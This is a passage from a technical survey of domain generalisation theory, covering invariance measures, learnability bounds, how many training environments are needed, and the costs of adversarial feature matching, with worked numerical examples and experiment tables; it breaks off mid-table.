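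Informativeness measures how far apart the classes are. For each pair of classes, it takes the environment in which the two are hardest to tell apart, and then it averages over pairs. With $K$ classes,

$$\mathcal{I}(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{y\neq y'}\,\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\, \rho\big(P(\phi^{e}\mid y),\,P(\phi^{e}\mid y')\big).$$

This is stricter than $I(Y;Z\mid E)$, which averages over environments. A feature that separates two diseases at nine hospitals but not at the tenth has zero informativeness for that pair.

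For the coloured digits, both quantities can be calculated from the flip rates. The errors in the table are for a readout that predicts the label from the feature, using the relationship between them in training.

| Feature | Informativeness in training | Variation in training | Variation including the test environment | Highest training error | Highest error anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
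| Digit shape | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20% | 90% |

### The expansion function

The learner can measure variation over the training environments, but the error elsewhere depends on variation over all environments. An expansion function $s$ links the two. It must be increasing, with $s(x)\ge x$ and $s(0)=0$, and it must approach zero as $x$ does. A problem is learnable if there are an expansion function $s$ and a threshold $\delta$ such that every feature with training informativeness of at least $\delta$ satisfies

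$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}) \le s\big(\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\big).$$

Features may vary many times more outside training than in it. The most important requirement is that a feature that hardly varies in training does not vary wildly elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues prove that the coloured-digit task is learnable with a linear expansion function. Its slope is the range of colour flip rates over all environments divided by their range in training. Here the slope is 0.8 divided by 0.1, so $s(x)=8x$. If the training rates had been 10% and 11%, the slope would have been 80. Calculating the slope requires the test environment's flip rate, which isn't available during training, so someone must assume an expansion function from outside knowledge.

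The definition includes informativeness because a feature can be constant in training merely because the training data lack what it detects. For example, if none of the training hospitals print a certain watermark on their X-rays, a feature that detects it is always zero, and so is its training variation. If a new hospital prints the watermark on half its images, the variation rises to 0.5, which no function $s$ with $s(0)=0$ can bound. But the feature did not help predict the label in training, so an informativeness threshold $\delta$ above zero excludes it. A higher threshold leaves fewer features for $s$ to bound, so $s$ can be flatter.

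The threshold can't rescue a problem in which the misleading feature is also the most informative one. Ye and colleagues give a version of the coloured digits in which every training image with label 0 has a red background and every one with label 1 a blue background, while the unseen environments reverse the colours. Background colour then has the highest possible informativeness, 1, and a training variation of 0, but its variation over all environments is 1. No expansion function exists at any threshold that colour can meet. The training data are equally compatible with a task about digits and a task about colours, and nothing in them favours one reading. (A threshold above 1 would make any problem "learnable", because no feature would qualify. The word therefore only means something together with a threshold that useful features reach.)

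### Features that are stable one by one but not together

A network's readout combines many features, and checking them one at a time is not enough. Ye and colleagues give an example meant to show this, but it fails under their own definition of variation, which conditions on the label. The example has two Gaussian features whose class centres are $(4,4)$ and $(-4,-4)$ in one environment, and $(4,-4)$ and $(-4,4)$ in the other. Each feature has the same distribution in both environments if we ignore the labels. Within a class, however, the second feature's centre moves between 4 and −4, so its variation is almost 1 and checking it alone would detect the change.

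A small change repairs it. Let the label be $y=\pm1$, and let both environments have

$$\phi_1 = y + n_1,\qquad \phi_2 = n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are Gaussian noise with variance 1. The correlation between $n_1$ and $n_2$ is +0.9 in environment A and −0.9 in environment B. Given the label, each feature has exactly the same distribution in both environments, so each has a variation of zero. In environment A, the second feature is a good measurement of the noise in the first, and the best linear readout subtracts most of it: $\phi_1 - 0.9\,\phi_2$ errs 1.1% of the time. In environment B, the same subtraction adds noise, and the error rises to 29.5%. A readout that used only $\phi_1$ would err 15.9% of the time in both.

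For this reason, the bounds use the largest variation of any weighted combination of the $d$ features in a representation $h$:

$$\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h,\mathcal{E}) = \sup_{\|\beta\|=1}\mathcal{V}(\beta^\top h,\,\mathcal{E}).$$

In the repaired example it is about 0.61, and both the sum and the difference of the two features reach this value. The informativeness of a representation, $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}(h,\mathcal{E})$, is likewise the informativeness of its least informative combination.

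### The upper and lower bounds

The bounds concern the gap between the highest error in any environment and the highest error in a training environment,

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f) - \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R^e(f),$$

for a bounded loss. Suppose the problem is learnable with expansion function $s$ at threshold $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}(h,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})$, with total variation as the distance. For any readout, however complicated, Ye and colleagues prove that

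$$\mathrm{err}(f) \le O\Big(s\big(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\big)^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2}\Big).$$

The number $\alpha$ describes how regular the features are. Within each class, their density must fall off quickly at large values. Its Fourier transform must also fall off quickly, so the density must be smooth. The proof first bounds the gap by the distance between the joint distributions of all $d$ features. It then uses the fact that one-dimensional projections determine a joint distribution, just as X-rays taken at many angles let a CT scanner reconstruct a body. If every projection changes little, the joint distribution can't change much.

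The drawback of this generality is the exponent, which is 1/4 when $\alpha = d$, so halving the bound requires a sixteenfold reduction in $s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup})$. If $d$ is much larger than $\alpha$, the exponent is close to zero and the bound barely changes with variation. With Gaussian features, $\alpha$ can be much larger than $d$, which brings the exponent close to 1, but the constant factor in the bound also depends on $\alpha$ and $d$.

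With a linear readout, each class score is a single projection, and the proof no longer needs to reconstruct the joint distribution. The smoothness conditions drop out, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{err}(f) \le O\big(s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}))\big).$$

The theorem requires a loss that is a sum of separate terms for each class score, such as a truncated squared error. It doesn't directly cover the usual cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit and can't be split up this way. The coloured digits show the same linear behaviour. Colour's variation expands from 0.1 in training to at most 0.8, and the error of a readout that follows colour rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.

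Both results limit only the gap, which is zero even for a constant representation. To get a low error in new environments, a model needs both low variation and a low training error, and it can only reach a low training error with informative features.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It applies to any expansion function $s$ that rises from zero with a finite slope above 1 and, near zero, stays above some line $kx$ with $k>1$. For each such function, there is a problem learnable with that function in which the best classifier at a given small level of training variation has a gap of at least a constant times $s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup})$. In their construction, one feature has class centres at $\pm r$ in every environment. The other feature's class centres swap sides between the two training environments and lie further apart in the unseen ones.

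As a numerical example, suppose the stable feature has centres at ±1 in every environment, while the unstable feature has centres at ±0.71 in training and ±1.41 in unseen environments. Both have noise of variance 1. A readout with a tenth of its squared weight on the unstable feature errs up to 23.4% of the time in training and up to 30.8% in the unseen environments. A readout that uses only the stable feature errs 15.9% of the time in every environment.

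The lower bound shows only that some problems are this bad. It also measures variation by a symmetric form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the upper bounds use total variation, so the upper and lower bounds match less exactly than their formulas suggest.

The requirement on $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}$ is hard to meet. If two classes have Gaussian features with different centres and the same covariance, any combination of features at right angles to the line between the centres has the same distribution in both classes, so its informativeness is zero. Every such representation with two or more features therefore has $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}=0$, and the theorem requires an expansion function at threshold zero, where even the watermark feature counts. Real features aren't exactly Gaussian, but a network with 2,048 features and far fewer classes has many directions in which all the class centres coincide.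 The theorem therefore probably fits small representations better than the last layer of a large network.

### Two million features from real networks

To see whether expansion functions exist outside constructed examples, Ye and colleagues used Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. They trained many ResNet-50 networks with more than five training methods and collected about 2 million features. They plotted each feature's variation over all environments against its variation over the training environments.

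With the informativeness threshold at zero, no expansion function fitted, because some uninformative features hardly varied in training but varied a great deal overall. Once the threshold reached about 0.15, the remaining features lay under a curve that went to zero, and higher thresholds allowed flatter curves. This supports the argument for including informativeness, because features that separated the classes and looked stable in training tended to stay stable.

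The evidence is weaker as a test of the theorems. One can draw a steep enough curve above any finite set of points with nonzero training variation, so the finding depends on how the points look near the origin. The plot also shows only individual features, whereas the theorems concern all their combinations. Finally, drawing the curve required data from the unseen environment, so a learner couldn't have used it to decide which features to trust.

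A second experiment tested a use that needs no data from unseen environments. Someone who has trained many models must choose one, and the usual criterion is accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. On the coloured digits this criterion is worse than useless, since models with higher validation accuracy had lower test accuracy. Ye and colleagues instead choose the model with the highest value of

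$$\text{validation accuracy} - r_0\times\text{variation}.$$

They set $r_0$ to the spread of accuracies divided by the spread of variations, among models within 10 percentage points of the best validation accuracy. They use this cutoff in place of the informativeness threshold, because a model needs informative features to reach a high validation accuracy. They apply the cutoff only to calculate $r_0$, and choose the final model from all the trained models.

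The criterion was tested on Office-Home, PACS and VLCS, three image datasets with four environments each. Each environment in turn served as the unseen one, with 200 trained models to choose from. The models were trained with ERM and four other methods, including invariant risk minimisation.

| Dataset | Accuracy when choosing by validation accuracy | Accuracy when also counting variation | Gain, percentage points |
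|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 1.66 |
| Office-Home | 67.09% | 68.09% | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.63 |

The new criterion picked a better model in nine of the twelve unseen environments, an equally good one in two and a worse one in one. More than half of the total improvement came from the art images in PACS and Office-Home, with gains of 3.5 and 3.9 points. Each figure comes from a single chosen model, with no repeated runs, so gains of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. The criterion also averages the variation of individual features, so it would miss the correlated pair described above. It seems a sensible and easily computed addition to validation accuracy, though the theorems don't guarantee that it works.

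*HYPO* (Bai, Ming et al., 2024) turned the two quantities into a training objective. Its network maps every image to a point on a sphere. Training pulls images of the same class towards a shared prototype, whichever environment they come from, and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. HYPO's accuracy was 88.0% on PACS, against 85.5% for ERM, and 71.7% on Office-Home, against 67.6%. On VLCS it beat ERM by only 0.7 points, and five other methods in the comparison did better than HYPO. Within each class, HYPO's features also differed less between the PACS training environments than ERM's did.

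Bai and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{V}^{\sup}$ over the training environments is small if the images lie close to their prototypes, the network is not too flexible and the sample is large. The sampling term shrinks with the sixth root of the number of examples, so halving it requires 64 times as many examples. The proof covers only variation across the training environments, and how much that variation grows in new environments depends on the unknown expansion function.

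### How many environments are enough

If the training environments are a random sample from a population, a statistical argument can replace the assumed expansion function. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some classifier in the learner's class has an error rate well below some limit, such as 30%, in every environment. The features need not be invariant in any sense. The goal is a classifier whose error exceeds the limit in at most a small fraction of new environments.

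Dwork and colleagues' learner selects the classifier whose highest error across the training environments is lowest. Minimising the average error instead can fail. They compare a classifier that errs 30% of the time in every environment with one that never errs in half of the environments and errs 50% of the time in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, but exceeds the error limit in half of the environments.

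Suppose a rule exceeds the limit in more than 10% of environments. The chance that $n$ random training environments include none of these is below $0.9^n$. With 1,000 candidate rules, the chance that any such rule passes in all $n$ training environments is below $1000\times0.9^n$. This bound falls under 5% at $n=94$, but the picture collections above have only three training environments at a time.

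Most classes contain infinitely many classifiers, so Dwork and colleagues replace the count of rules by a "domain shattering dimension" $k$. This is the size of the largest set of environments that the class can split in every possible way. For each way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier must have an error below $\tau-\alpha$ throughout one group and above $\tau$ throughout the other, where $\tau$ is the limit and $\alpha$ a margin. A large $k$ means that success in some environments gives little information about success in others. With probability $1-\eta$, the fraction of new environments in which the chosen classifier exceeds the limit is at most

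$$O\left(\frac{k\log^2 n + \log(1/\eta)}{n}\right).$$

They also show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in general, although the proof needs a slightly larger family of environments and a somewhat stricter limit.

The dimension $k$ is at most proportional to $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It can be much smaller. For example, if hospitals fall into five types, and any good classifier has nearly the same error at all hospitals of one type, then $k$ is at most five, however many features the classifier uses. The learner also needs roughly $v/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each environment to estimate errors to within $\varepsilon$.

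The guarantee depends on the random sample of environments. With only the two training environments of the coloured digits, minimising the highest error selects colour, because colour's highest training error is 20%, while shape's is 25%. If reversed environments are rarer than the tolerated fraction, choosing colour is consistent with the theorem even in the long run. The theorem limits how often a model fails in new environments, but not how badly.

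The margin $\alpha$ is also essential. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) study predictors that may return several labels, such as both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for an ambiguous X-ray. Such a predictor succeeds in an environment if, for every class, the rate at which it misses the correct label is below a fixed limit. This definition has no margin, so a tiny difference in that rate can turn a success into a failure. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the environments, no finite number of them makes the observed success rates of all linear predictors with two or more features reliable at once.

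The two results are compatible, because the bound on $k$ also grows without limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Tsibulsky and colleagues restore a finite number by assuming that each class is Gaussian in every environment, and that environments can move it and rescale its spread but not change the shape of its covariance. A sufficient number of environments is then of order

$$\frac{K^2\big(d+\log(K/\eta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

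for $K$ classes, $d$ features and a tolerated failure fraction $\varepsilon$. For two classes, ten features, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5,500, before an unspecified constant. The figure is probably pessimistic, since the other bound shrinks with $1/n$ and this one only with $1/\sqrt{n}$. (These counts are for learning in general, and the number of environments that invariant risk minimisation needs is a separate matter.)

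### When a few labelled examples from the new environment help

A learner with data from three hospitals can't collect data from 94, but it may be able to label a few X-rays from the hospital where the model will run. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a learner gains from a list of feature sets that might be invariant, for linear regression with squared error. This is domain adaptation, as in the example where drug doses revealed a hospital's diagnostic criteria, but here the learner sees labels from the new environment.

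Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer, with two causes $X_1$ and $X_2$ and two symptoms $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1+X_2+\text{noise},\qquad X_3 = Y+\text{noise}+\text{shift},\qquad X_4 = Y+\text{noise}.$$

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom move up by an amount $t$. Three models trained on the old population then have these errors in the new one:

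| Features used | Relation to the label unchanged? | Mean squared error in the new population |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes | yes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom $X_4$ | yes | 1/2 |
| All four | no | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The full model has the lowest error of the three up to $t\approx1.22$, even though it relies on a symptom that shifts. At $t=3$ its error is 1.33, higher than that of the model using only the causes. An invariant feature set is therefore not always the right choice for a particular target. Among invariant sets, the more informative one has lower error.

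The example also shows how invariance seen in training can fail to carry over. Suppose two training populations differ only in $X_1$. All eight feature sets that contain $X_1$ pass a test for invariance, but only two remain invariant in the new population. The method of Peters and colleagues keeps the features common to all the sets that pass, which here is only $X_1$. The other cause also shifts in the new population, so the error of a model that uses only $X_1$ grows without limit as $t$ increases.

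Labelled target examples let the learner test the candidates. Kostin and colleagues train one model per candidate set on the old data and split the target examples in two. They fit a model from scratch on one half and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. They use the other half to form a weighted combination of the remaining candidates, reject those far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes. If no candidate survives the initial comparison, they use the model trained on target data alone. The resulting model is never much worse than one trained on the target examples alone, provided that the data are bounded, no features nearly duplicate each other, and there are somewhat more target examples than features.

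Whether the learner does better than that depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. If old data is plentiful and the best candidate is good, about $(\log M)/\Delta$ target examples are enough to match that candidate, where $M$ is the number of candidates left after the initial comparison. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can require about $1/\Delta^2$. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.05 means 400 examples instead of 20.

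With fewer than roughly $1/\Delta$ examples, no method can reliably use the list of candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove this for two candidates, even with unlimited old data. Any rule that picks one of the two will, in some cases, have a fixed chance of choosing the worse one. An algorithm that may output any model still has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$. However, candidates that are hard to tell apart also have similar errors, so choosing the worse of two adds only $\Delta$ to the error.

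Large shifts are therefore easier to handle than moderate ones. When a shift adds an amount proportional to $t$ to some variables in a linear model, the error of non-invariant sets typically grows with $t^2$ while that of invariant sets stays constant, so a few examples are enough to detect the difference. In simulations of the skin-cancer model with four target examples, the procedure did well for small and large $t$. At moderate $t$, it couldn't reject the unstable candidates and did worse than the best invariant model. Using eight examples removed much of this excess error.

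Finding good candidate feature sets can be harder than choosing among them. Kostin and colleagues also applied their procedure to the activity of ten genes in human cells, predicting one gene from the other nine under experimental interventions. They had no causal knowledge to narrow the candidates, so they had to start from all 512 possible feature sets. None passed the invariance test, probably because many unmeasured factors influence several genes.

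## Matching features across environments: the method, its cost and its repair

Unlike in the gene example, we can't test every possible feature set when a network computes its features from pixels, so training has to shape the features themselves. Marginal invariance is the easiest of the three conditions to train for, because measuring it requires only the inputs and a record of which environment each came from, not labels. This suited domain adaptation, where the target inputs are unlabelled. In domain generalisation, we match features across the training environments and hope that they will also match in unseen ones.

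### Training an encoder against a discriminator

Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which receives the features and predicts which environment each example came from. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these predictions accurate. It adjusts the encoder, the part of the model that computes the features, to make them inaccurate while still letting the readout predict the label. For an encoder $f$, a readout $w$ and a discriminator $d$, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, give an objective equivalent to

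$$\min_{f,\,w}\;\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log w(Y\mid Z)+\gamma\log d(E\mid Z)\big],\qquad Z=f(X).$$

The first term is the usual log loss for the label. The second is the discriminator's log loss with its sign reversed, so the discriminator is trained to lower that loss and the encoder to raise it. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the second term counts in the encoder's training relative to predicting the label.

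For a fixed encoder, the best readout has an average loss of $H(Y\mid Z)$, and by the same reasoning the best discriminator has a loss of $H(E\mid Z)$. Substituting both leaves a problem for the encoder alone:

$$\min_f\; H(Y\mid Z)-\gamma\,H(E\mid Z).$$

Since $H(Y)$ and $H(E)$ are fixed, this is the same as maximising $I(Y;Z)-\gamma\,I(Z;E)$. With two equally large environments, $H(E\mid Z)$ can be at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the discriminator can do no better than toss a coin. (A real discriminator may be too small or too poorly trained to find a difference that exists, so failing to predict the environment is weaker evidence of invariance than the formula suggests.)

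Ordinary gradient descent on the discriminator's loss would make the environments easier to tell apart, because it would also adjust the encoder to help the discriminator. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solves this with a gradient reversal layer between the two networks. On the forward pass, the layer leaves the features unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by a negative number before the gradient reaches the encoder. The same step then improves the discriminator and adjusts the encoder to make the discriminator's task harder. Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function", because no actual function can equal its input and also have a derivative of −1.

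Other methods replace the discriminator with a fixed measure of distance. CORAL (short for correlation alignment) penalises differences between the covariance matrices of the features in different environments. It can miss other differences. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same variance as a standard Gaussian feature. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the features, and with a suitable choice of functions it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Both methods are simpler to optimise than two networks trained against each other, but they are meant to achieve the same condition and have the same problems, described below.

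### The bound behind matching and the term it ignores

The theoretical case for matching comes from the Ben-David bound, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe as the foundation of many adaptation methods. Take a labelled source environment $S$, an unlabelled target $T$ and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

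$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\mathrm{dist}(S,T)+\lambda^*,\qquad \lambda^*=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big],$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the two environments. To get the distance, take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree with each other in $S$ and in $T$. The largest difference, over all pairs, is $\mathrm{dist}(S,T)$. Estimating it requires no labels.

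To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest combined error, $\lambda^*$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the target at most $\mathrm{dist}(S,T)$ more often than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Training on source labels reduces the first term, and matching reduces the second. Estimating the third, $\lambda^*$, requires target labels, so methods of this kind ignore it. When the classifier's only input is $Z$, $\lambda^*$ is the smallest combined error that any classifier using $Z$ can achieve. The encoder can make this error much larger than it is for classifiers of the original inputs, even if one of those works well in both environments.

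Zhao and colleagues use single-number inputs to show how badly this can fail. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is always right in both environments, so $\lambda^*=0$.

An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads the features of both environments evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But a source input of −0.2, with label 1, and a target input of 1.8, with label 0, both become 0.8. Above 0.5, the label is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and below 0.5 it is the reverse. Any prediction a classifier makes from $Z$ is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so a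 classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%. The bound still holds, because $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1.

A different encoder would have worked. If it adds 1 to source inputs as before but maps a target input $x$ to $2-x$, the features again match perfectly, and label 1 now lies above 0.5 in both environments. Both encoders have zero source error and zero distance, so we could tell them apart only by using target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states more generally that reliable adaptation is not guaranteed, by matching or by any other method, even if some matched representation is optimal for prediction.

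In domain generalisation, the learner has labels in every training environment. If $S$ and $T$ were both training environments, it would detect the bad encoder, because no readout on the encoder's features could do better than 50% on average. It can't make this check for the hospital where the model will run, because it can measure neither the distance nor $\lambda^*$ for that hospital.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces $\lambda^*$ with the difference between the two environments' correct labelling rules, averaged over inputs from whichever environment makes it smaller. In the matched feature space of the counterexample, this difference is 1. Matching therefore lacks a condition close to predictive invariance. The counterexample violates predictive invariance as strongly as a yes-or-no label allows, because given $Z$, knowing the environment provides the full 1 bit needed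 to determine the label.

### Two hospitals with different disease rates

The counterexample depends on an unlucky encoder. When the labels have different frequencies in different environments, every matched representation has a cost.

Suppose that hospitals A and B have the same number of patients, that 50% of patients are sick at A and 10% at B, and that an X-ray contains a certain marker exactly when the patient is sick. A model that uses the marker makes no errors at either hospital, but marginal invariance rules it out because the marker is more common at A than at B. A model with matched features must call the same share of patients sick at both hospitals, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%, an average of at least 20%. For example, if it calls 50% of patients sick, it can be perfect at A but must be wrong about at least 40% of patients at B.

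Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound of this kind:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{labels})-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{features})\big)^2,$$

provided that the labels differ more than the features do. Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two environments, whose square lies between 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. For the two hospitals, the squared distance between the label distributions is 0.147 bits, so with matched features the theorem guarantees a combined error of only about 7%. Counting how many patients the model calls sick gave 40%. The theorem is correct but loose. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the consequence that methods which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally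 flawed" when label distributions differ.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with a label that is positive 50% of the time in the source and 90% in the target. They say a matched classifier would be at most 20% accurate in the target, which appears to be a mistake. A matched classifier that is perfect in the source labels half the examples positive in both environments, so its target accuracy is between 40% and 60%. That is still poor, given that ordinary training on the source would have worked.

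Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training adversarially on MNIST, postal digits (USPS) and house numbers (SVHN), three sets of digit images with different label frequencies. In four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theorem, but an encoder that matched source digits to the wrong target digits, as in the counterexample, could produce the same curve.

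#### When full invariance and the best predictions conflict

Akuzawa and colleagues state the conflict in terms of entropy, for any number of classes and environments. Full invariance means $H(E\mid Z)=H(E)$: the features leave the environment as uncertain as it was. The best possible prediction, measured by log loss, means $H(Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid X)$: the features are as useful as the whole input. For any representation,

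$$H(E\mid Z)\;\le\; H(E,Y\mid Z)\;=\;H(Y\mid Z)+H(E\mid Y,Z)\;\le\; H(Y\mid Z)+H(E\mid Y).$$

The first step holds because two unknowns are at least as uncertain as one, and the last because dropping $Z$ from the condition can only add uncertainty. If a representation had both properties, we could substitute them and get $H(E)\le H(Y\mid X)+H(E\mid Y)$, or

$$I(E;Y)\le H(Y\mid X).$$

So if the label carries more information about the environment than the label noise, $H(Y\mid X)$, no representation can have both properties. In the hospital example, the label carries 0.147 bits about the hospital and there is no label noise, so no representation can have both.

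The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the conflict is more common than the theorem suggests. If a random 5% of the diagnoses are wrong, the noise is 0.29 bits and the label carries only 0.11 bits about the hospital. The theorem then no longer applies, but the conflict remains. Suppose that, once the image is known, the hospital gives no further information about the label. A representation that predicts as well as the image must then give every patient the same probability of disease as the image does. The average of these probabilities over a hospital's patients equals its disease rate. If the features had the same distribution at both hospitals, the averages would be equal, and so would the disease rates. Under this assumption, if the disease rates differ at all, a representation cannot both match the features across hospitals and predict as well as the image.

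#### The exact price

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate how much a matched representation can keep. They assume a yes-or-no label, two environments, and inputs that determine both the label and the environment. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in how often the label is positive. Then

$$\max_{Z:\,I(Z;E)=0} I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-\Delta\cdot H(E).$$

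For the two hospitals, $H(Y)$ is 0.881 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and $H(E)$ is 1 bit, so a matched representation can keep at most 0.481 bits. The best one sorts patients into three groups, each making up the same share of patients at both hospitals. The first group is 10% of patients, all sick, and the second is 50%, all healthy. The third is the remaining 40%, who are all sick at A and all healthy at B.

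To sort patients this way, the encoder must recognise the hospital from the image and encode its patients accordingly. The environment-dependence term in the information identity, $I(Y;E\mid Z)$, is zero for the marker alone and 0.4 bits for the best matched representation. Here, matching the features creates the kind of dependence that makes a model fail in new environments. If the images did not reveal the hospital and the marker were their only useful content, no informative feature could satisfy the matching constraint.

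At the opposite extreme, Zhao, Dan and colleagues calculate that a representation that keeps everything about the label must carry at least $I(E;Y)$ bits about the environment, here 0.147. A model can reach any compromise between two representations by choosing between them at random for each example. For numerical labels and squared error, full invariance loses at least a share $\rho^2$ of the label's variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the environment variable. If the correlation is 0.5, that share is a quarter. These losses are measured on the mix of training environments. They don't determine the error at a new hospital, which could have any disease rate, but a representation that has discarded the marker is unlikely to do well anywhere.

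### Removing only the excess information

The inequality that proves the conflict also suggests a repair. Without label noise, a representation that predicts perfectly has $H(Y\mid Z)=0$, so $H(E\mid Z)$ can be at most $H(E\mid Y)$. Akuzawa and colleagues therefore aim for $H(E\mid Z)=H(E\mid Y)$, which lets the features carry as much information about the environment as the label does. Training should remove the rest.

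Their method, AFLAC, keeps the discriminator but trains the encoder to minimise, for each training example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p(E\mid Y)$, the share of training examples with that label that come from each environment, and the discriminator's output $d(E\mid Z)$. In the hospital example, 83% of sick patients and 36% of healthy patients are at hospital A. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the discriminator's output towards 50% for everyone, while AFLAC trains the encoder until the discriminator gives 83% for sick patients and 36% for healthy ones, a target the marker satisfies exactly.

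If the features determine the label, this target is the same as class-conditional invariance. If the labels are noisy, a sick and a healthy patient may have identical features but different target probabilities, so the penalty can't reach zero.

Akuzawa and colleagues tested AFLAC on rotated digits, in which each angle from 0° to 75° is an environment. They made the digits 0 to 4 rarer at some angles and kept 5 to 9 equally common. They also used three real datasets: PACS (pictures in four styles), WISDM (motion-sensor data from people walking, jogging or climbing stairs) and IEMOCAP (emotional speech by ten actors). Labels and environments are related in these too. Some unathletic participants in WISDM avoided the strenuous activities, and people make up a larger share of the photographs in PACS than of the sketches.

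The most useful comparison is between AFLAC and a version of it that replaces $p(E\mid Y)$ with $p(E)$ and so aims for full invariance. The two differ only in whether they account for the link between label and environment. The figures are average accuracies in unseen environments.

| Data | ERM | Ordinary adversarial training | AFLAC changed to aim for full invariance | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
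| Digits, strong steady decline | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Digits, mild steady decline | 92.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Digits, alternating frequencies | 90.6% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| PACS | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| WISDM | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

(The PACS figures are much lower than those in the previous section because this experiment used AlexNet, an older and weaker network.)

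AFLAC beats the full-invariance version on all six, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The digits provide the clearest evidence about the cause. With unrotated digits as the unseen environment, AFLAC's relative advantage in the strong-decline version was 3.6% for the digits whose frequency varied and 1.9% for the others. In the alternating version, the figures were 4.5% and −0.2%. In the mild version, the advantage was smaller for the digits whose frequency varied, at 1.2% compared with 1.6% for the others.

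The results on real data are less convincing. On IEMOCAP, AFLAC's whole advantage over the full-invariance version comes from one actor, for whom AFLAC scored 74.3% and the other version 64.7%. Without him, AFLAC would be slightly behind on average. Ordinary adversarial training did worse than ERM because of the same actor, for whom it scored 47.2% and ERM 76.6%. On PACS and WISDM, AFLAC improved on ERM by only 0.6 and 0.4 points. The repair removes a defect of matching, but these experiments don't show that a repaired matching method is much better than ERM.

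### The colour shortcut passes the test

Matching is too strict when label frequencies differ between environments. In the coloured-digit task, it is too lenient and accepts colour, because colour is balanced in every environment and so has the same marginal distribution in each. The table gives the relevant quantities for the two training environments, calculated from the flip rates.

| Representation | Pooled information $I(Y;Z)$, bits | Marginal penalty $I(Z;E)$, bits | Class-conditional penalty $I(Z;E\mid Y)$, bits |
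|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
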